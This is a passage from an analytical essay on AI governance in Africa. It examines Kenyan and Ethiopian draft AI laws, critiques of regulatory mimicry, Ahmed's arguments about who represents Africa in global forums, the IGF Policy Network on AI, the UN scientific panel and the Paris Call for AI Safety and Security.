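- **Kenya (2026).** The bill borrows heavily from the AI Act, according to TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026). Its sponsor, Senator Karen Nyamu, wants to fill gaps in Kenyan law and align it with global standards, as Nyarangi (2026), in *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*, reports. But the bill is less detailed than the European law and has broader criminal penalties, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Continent-First Legislative Move*.
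- **Ethiopia (2025).** The draft law bans certain systems and sorts others by risk, much as the EU does, Yilma and Wodajo write. It also adds criminal sanctions. The Ethiopian AI Institute, which would have regulatory powers under the draft, already has a mandate to develop and sell AI products and to help the police with AI-related crime.

Neither government has simply copied the European text, but Ethiopia's draft best illustrates Ahmed's point about institutions. A risk-based law works only if someone impartial decides what is risky, and an institute that sells AI has an obvious interest in that decision. Ethiopia may end up with Europe's risk categories but no independent regulator.

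In *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, Effoduh (2026) examines the AU strategy and national initiatives in Morocco and Nigeria and finds that they import foreign models with little adaptation to local legal traditions and ways of knowing. Effoduh calls this "regulatory mimicry" and says it makes Africa more dependent while its governments talk of digital sovereignty. Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025) had described the same AU strategy in *TWAILing AI Governance* as "an act of defiance against digital coloniality".

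The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the strategy's aims, such as local skills and cooperation among African countries, are its own, while many of its tools resemble European ones. Whether that counts as mimicry depends on how much the tools matter. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because governments facing the same problem may reasonably choose the same solution, and European countries often copy each other's laws. A better test is whether officials considered alternatives and changed what would not work locally. Some analysts still see gaps in the local relevance of Kenya's bill, according to Mwanaspoti's *Why gaps in AI Bill could expose Kenya to data exploitation risks*, but Parliament has not passed the bill and can still fill them.

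### Local values and abusive governments

Ethical pluralism has a risk that Ahmed's essay does not discuss. Governments usually decide what counts as a country's values, and an authoritarian one can dismiss any limit on surveillance as a foreign idea. Such a government might want to keep several practices that the EU bans, including social scoring and (with exceptions) police use of live facial recognition in public places, so dissidents may be safer under a law modelled on the EU's than under one their own government designed.

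Ahmed and Mehari Taddele Maru begin to answer this question in an article on African elections, written two months before the essay. In the version that Stuff (2024) reprinted, they argue that African states should exercise sovereignty over AI by developing systems "fit for local purposes" instead of just importing them. They also warn of dangers at home, mentioning complaints about surveillance and weak data protection involving Kenya's national ID system and Nigerian telecommunications companies. They ask for rules against using AI to manipulate elections or suppress the opposition, with penalties and remedies for violations.

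They also want guidelines that promote "African cultural values that protect human rights". Read strictly, the last four words mean that a local value deserves support only if it is compatible with human rights. That would answer the objection in principle by giving pluralism a minimum standard that no government can opt out of.

It also brings her closer to the EU than the essay suggests. Both want legal limits on manipulation and surveillance, and they disagree mostly about who writes those limits and how well they suit local conditions. Enforcement is the weak point, because Ahmed and Maru rely on African states to oversee how all parties use AI, including the ruling party. The guidelines they cite as a model, from the Association of African Electoral Authorities, at least come from outside any single government. But an electoral commission or court that depends on the president is unlikely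 to punish the president's campaign for misusing AI.

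## Who speaks for Africa when AI rules are made, and what she would change

African parliaments can amend the laws they copy, but they have much less influence over international forums. Ahmed argues that Western technical experts and policymakers dominate those forums, while people from the Global Majority remain underrepresented. More contentiously, she thinks that donors in South Africa often support a privileged minority that claims to speak for Africans.

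### Western experts in global forums

Ahmed explains the first claim mostly by differences in resources. Researchers in the Global North have more funding and better access to academic networks, so they lead much of the research on AI ethics, law and policy. They tend to choose problems and solutions that make sense in their own countries, and may overlook or misread what matters elsewhere. Ahmed gives no attendance lists, speaker counts or budgets to measure this dominance.

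Others have said much the same. In 2020, the UN Secretary-General noted a lack of representation in international cooperation on AI, according to the Policy Network on AI's *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025). In June 2025, Ivana Bartoletti of the technology company Wipro told a UN forum that the North had prevailed in groups such as the G7 and G20, but "not the UN necessarily", according to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, *Global AI Governance Reimagining IGFs Role And Impact* (2025). The distinction matters because the G7 is a group of rich countries by design, whereas every member state has a vote in the UN General Assembly. Ahmed writes of "many global AI forums" without saying which.

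Representation can mean a seat at a meeting, the resources to use it, or a say in the decision. A country may have a seat but lack visas, travel money, interpreters or staff with time to read the drafts. A delegation that has all of these may still have no say, because the meeting decides nothing or someone else decides afterwards. In the essay, Ahmed mainly asks for seats and resources, but the equal voice she wants in the Partnership on AI interview would also require a say in decisions.

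### The "voices of African people"

Apartheid left South Africa with deep racial and economic divides, and Ahmed argues that these also determine who represents the country abroad. She says funders support self-appointed "privileged minorities" who present themselves internationally as the voices of African people and advocates of African values. She thinks they reflect their own interests, or those of the aid business and the Western institutions they belong to, more than the views of the indigenous majority. They benefited from colonisation and apartheid, she adds, so they have little reason to challenge a system that rewards them.

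Ahmed's only evidence is a quotation from the World Bank, which says that South Africa's history of exclusion is visible in its digital economy and that many people remain cut off from its opportunities. The quotation supports her description of the country, but it does not show who receives donor money for work on AI policy or who speaks at international meetings. She gives no cases or figures on either, though donors' grant records and conference programmes would be a reasonable place to start looking for them.

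The mechanism she describes is plausible. Donors look for applicants who write good proposals in English, have managed grants before and already know people in the field. South Africans whose families had better schools and more money under apartheid are more likely to meet those requirements, even if no donor intends to favour them. Ahmed has probably seen some of this herself, but she also has a stake in the question, because she runs a think tank that may compete with other South African organisations for money and invitations.

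Ahmed says that privileged leaders often gain legitimacy through "tokenistic relationships with Indigenous subordinates", but she does not explain how to tell which relationships are tokenistic. This makes her claim hard to test, because a critic can fault an organisation for having no black staff and call any it does have tokens. Who sets the organisation's priorities and controls its budget would be a better guide than who appears in its publicity.

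A speaker's legitimacy depends partly on what they claim. A lawyer who knows a data protection law can explain it without anyone's permission. Someone who claims to convey "African values" should be able to say whom they consulted, what they changed as a result, who pays them and who could replace them. A minister or trade union delegate can usually say who could replace them more easily than the head of a think tank can.

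Identity alone does not answer these questions. A professional in Johannesburg, of any race, may live very differently from a farm worker in Limpopo, and black South Africans disagree with each other about politics. Shared experience still helps, since people who have lived with a problem may notice things that others miss, and communities may trust them more. But Ahmed's remedy includes leadership by "indigenous technical experts representing their communities", and an expert can belong to a community that has not chosen them to speak for it. This gap is similar to the one she criticises. Anyone who depends on donors' money also has an incentive to please them, whatever their background.

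### Her reforms and who would have to act

Ahmed's proposals are spread over the essay and the Partnership on AI interview. Apart from ethical pluralism, they come to six main reforms:

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Seats and money for underrepresented groups | UN bodies, summit hosts and funders | Someone has to choose who represents each group |
| AI solutions suited to local conditions | African governments, companies and local experts, with outside funding | Local developers often lack computing power and capital |
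| Jointly designed and funded governance frameworks | Governments, companies, civil society and donors | Whoever pays can still set the terms |
| Reform of the forums where states make agreements | Member states, including the most powerful | Some of them would lose influence |
| Long-term aid in place of short donor programmes | Donor governments and development agencies | Donors want results within a budget cycle |
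| Research that values local knowledge | Universities, research funders and governments | Career rewards often favour work for well-known foreign journals |

Most of these reforms depend on governments and institutions that benefit from the present arrangements. Ahmed says international agreements need political will and "time bound practical interventions", but she sets no dates or amounts and doesn't say who should go first. African governments could start building local research and expertise without anyone's permission, but they would need money.

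Ahmed objects to donors setting the agenda for aid, to short programmes that leave countries dependent, and to tied aid, which requires the recipient to buy from suppliers in the donor country. She wants long-term investment in infrastructure, education and governance, with strategies that donors and local people design together. Long-term investment suits enforcement well, since a two-year programme can pay for workshops and a draft AI strategy but not for a permanent regulator.

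Donors could reply that short programmes let them stop paying for work that fails. Longer commitments would need some other check, such as published results or reviews by people the programme is meant to help. Longer commitments would also make Ahmed's complaint about South Africa more serious, because a donor that picks the wrong partner does more harm over ten years than over two.

### Her statement on the Global Digital Compact

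Ahmed had asked for some of the same things in February 2024, when UN member states were consulting on the Global Digital Compact. In her statement, published by the D4D Hub, she asked for projects that use existing local expertise and for the "co-creation of technical assistance", meaning that recipients help design it. She also asked for pooled resources, stronger oversight, digital skills at every level of education and a fairer distribution of wealth from the data economy.

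The statement doesn't criticize donors or mention colonialism. Ahmed asks for cooperation among states and other groups, but not for reform of the forums where they cooperate. Technical assistance would continue, with more local involvement. The milder wording is understandable because she was speaking for the whole advisory group. But it also makes it easier for donors to accept the requests without changing much, since they can hold a consultation and call the result co-creation.

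After states adopted the Compact that September, Partnership on AI asked her how the agreement could bring the benefits of AI to South African communities. She returned to the history of inequality and extraction, and did not call any commitment in the Compact especially useful or inadequate. The Compact's main results for AI governance came later, in August 2025, when the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue.

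### The Policy Network on AI

PNAI is Ahmed's most practical attempt at inclusion, though she shares the work with many others. It belongs to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Participants at the 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa proposed the network, and it began work in 2023. Anyone can join its mailing list and online meetings, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF Policy Network on AI*.

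Its working groups have produced one main report a year:

- **2023:** a report on making different countries' AI rules work together, on gender and race, and on the environment.
- **2024:** a report on legal liability, compatible rules, environmental sustainability and labour.
- **2025:** a policy brief on how PNAI and the IGF could have more influence on AI governance.

Ahmed presented this work at the IGF in Lillestrøm, Norway, on 25 June 2025. She said that PNAI prioritises voices from the Global South and takes up subjects that many other forums avoid, including human dignity, mental well-being and environmental protection. The programme was fairly mixed. Of the eight people on it, three came from African organisations (including Ahmed and the moderator), two from Latin America and one from China.

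The session also showed why an open invitation is not enough. *IGF 2025 Global AI Governance*, the official session report (Nisar, Zunair and colleagues, 2025), lists visas, funding and language as barriers that keep people from the Global South out of international AI meetings. Paloma Lara-Castro of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, warned that concentrating discussions in New York makes all three worse. PNAI's online meetings save participants the cost of a visa and a flight, but they help less with language, and somebody still has to pay for participants' time.

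In the 2025 brief, the Policy Network on AI (PNAI) recommends checking how representative it is by publishing data on its active contributors every year and watching for any region or group that starts to dominate. It also proposes mentors for newcomers and a regular introduction for members from poorer countries and small islands. The contributor data would be particularly useful because a few well-funded people may do most of the writing even on a mailing list that anyone can join.

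### Can recommendations shift power?

PNAI can only make recommendations. Its mandate is renewed one year at a time and it has no dedicated budget to carry out its proposals, which is why it wants to become a permanent part of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). One of its members asked the panel in Lillestrøm how PNAI could gain more influence over policy. The moderator passed the question to Shuyan Wu of the China Mobile research institute, who spoke about diversity, trust and equal access to resources, according to the IGF transcript. These are good reasons for governments to listen to PNAI, though they aren't required to.

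Recommendations sometimes lead to new institutions. A temporary UN advisory body proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in 2024, and the General Assembly created both a year later. That body had advantages that PNAI lacks, since the Secretary-General had convened it and member states were already negotiating the Compact. PNAI has sent comments to several UN consultations, including the one on the Compact, but this doesn't show that governments changed anything as a result.

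At the same session, William Bird of Media Monitoring Africa argued that most African states are too weak to challenge multinational technology companies alone, so they should act together and impose "huge fines". This would give them a say without needing an invitation, but they would have to agree on common rules and enforce them, which is much harder than agreeing on a report. PNAI is better placed to influence governments' discussions than their decisions, but it could help them prepare, for example by collecting evidence and comparing laws.

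### Africans on the UN scientific panel

Ahmed wrote her essay before the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI existed, and its membership is some evidence against her first claim. Eight of its 40 members are nationals of African countries (Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda), according to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. That is 20% of the seats, about the same as Africa's share of the world's population.

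Another ten members come from the UN's Asia-Pacific group, four from its Latin American and Caribbean group, and three from its Eastern European group. The remaining 15 come from the Western European and other states group, which includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. These countries have roughly an eighth of the world's people, so the West is still overrepresented, but it does not have a majority of the members.

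The UN sought this balance deliberately. According to its *FAQ*, it chose the members from over 2,600 applicants in more than 140 countries, weighed geography and gender as well as expertise, and allowed no more than two members of any nationality. The panel's first co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

The members' jobs support Ahmed's argument about resources more than their nationalities do. Three of the eight Africans work at universities in the United States, Canada and Switzerland. A fourth is a professor in Luxembourg who also co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso, and a fifth leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. This suggests that a post at a rich foreign institution is still a common route to this kind of recognition, although eight people are a small sample and such posts don't make them less African or less independent.

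Three panel members lead laboratories at public universities in sub-Saharan Africa under the AI4D programme, according to IDRC, the Canadian development research funder that supports it. This kind of support for local research is close to what Ahmed wants from aid. It also shows why foreign funding alone is a poor test of an African expert's independence, since almost any serious research programme on the continent may need some.

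However, the panel has little power. It will assess research and publish an annual report, but it cannot set rules or even prescribe policy. Its members serve as individuals, so the eight Africans do not speak for their governments or for Africa. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026 (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The United States voted against and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" by the UN. The United States, which has many of the leading AI companies, is therefore among the countries least likely to follow the panel's advice.

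### The UN dialogue and the Paris Call

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all member states, so every African government can take part. The UN scheduled the first full session for Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and plans the next for New York in 2027. No regional breakdown of attendance in Geneva appears to be available, so it is hard to say how many African governments took part or sent specialists. Both cities are expensive, and many African delegates need visas to reach them. The dialogue is also not a regulatory body, so even a well-staffed delegation cannot secure binding rules there.

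Africa had a much smaller part in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The published lists of signatories conflict, but neither includes more than one African state. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian list was open to new endorsements, which may explain the difference.

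Sierra Leone's president, Julius Maada Bio, has demanded a greater African voice in global governance, according to his office's *Sierra Leone’s President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*. None of the companies on either list is African. The declaration mostly concerns dangerous misuse of advanced models and loss of control over them, and does not mention data workers' pay, the mining of minerals or the languages that AI systems handle badly.

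A short list of signatories does not prove that anyone shut Africans out. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Governments may stay away because they disagree or have other priorities, and it is unclear which African governments France invited.

Still, the Paris Call brought governments closer than the UN panel did to the people who decide how AI works. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, and developers promised to disclose known risks and build ways to shut their models down. These promises are voluntary, so signing gives a government little control over the companies. If a company breaks its promises, Finland can still use EU law and access to the EU market as leverage. Sierra Leone has no market of that size to use unless African states combine theirs, as Bird proposed.
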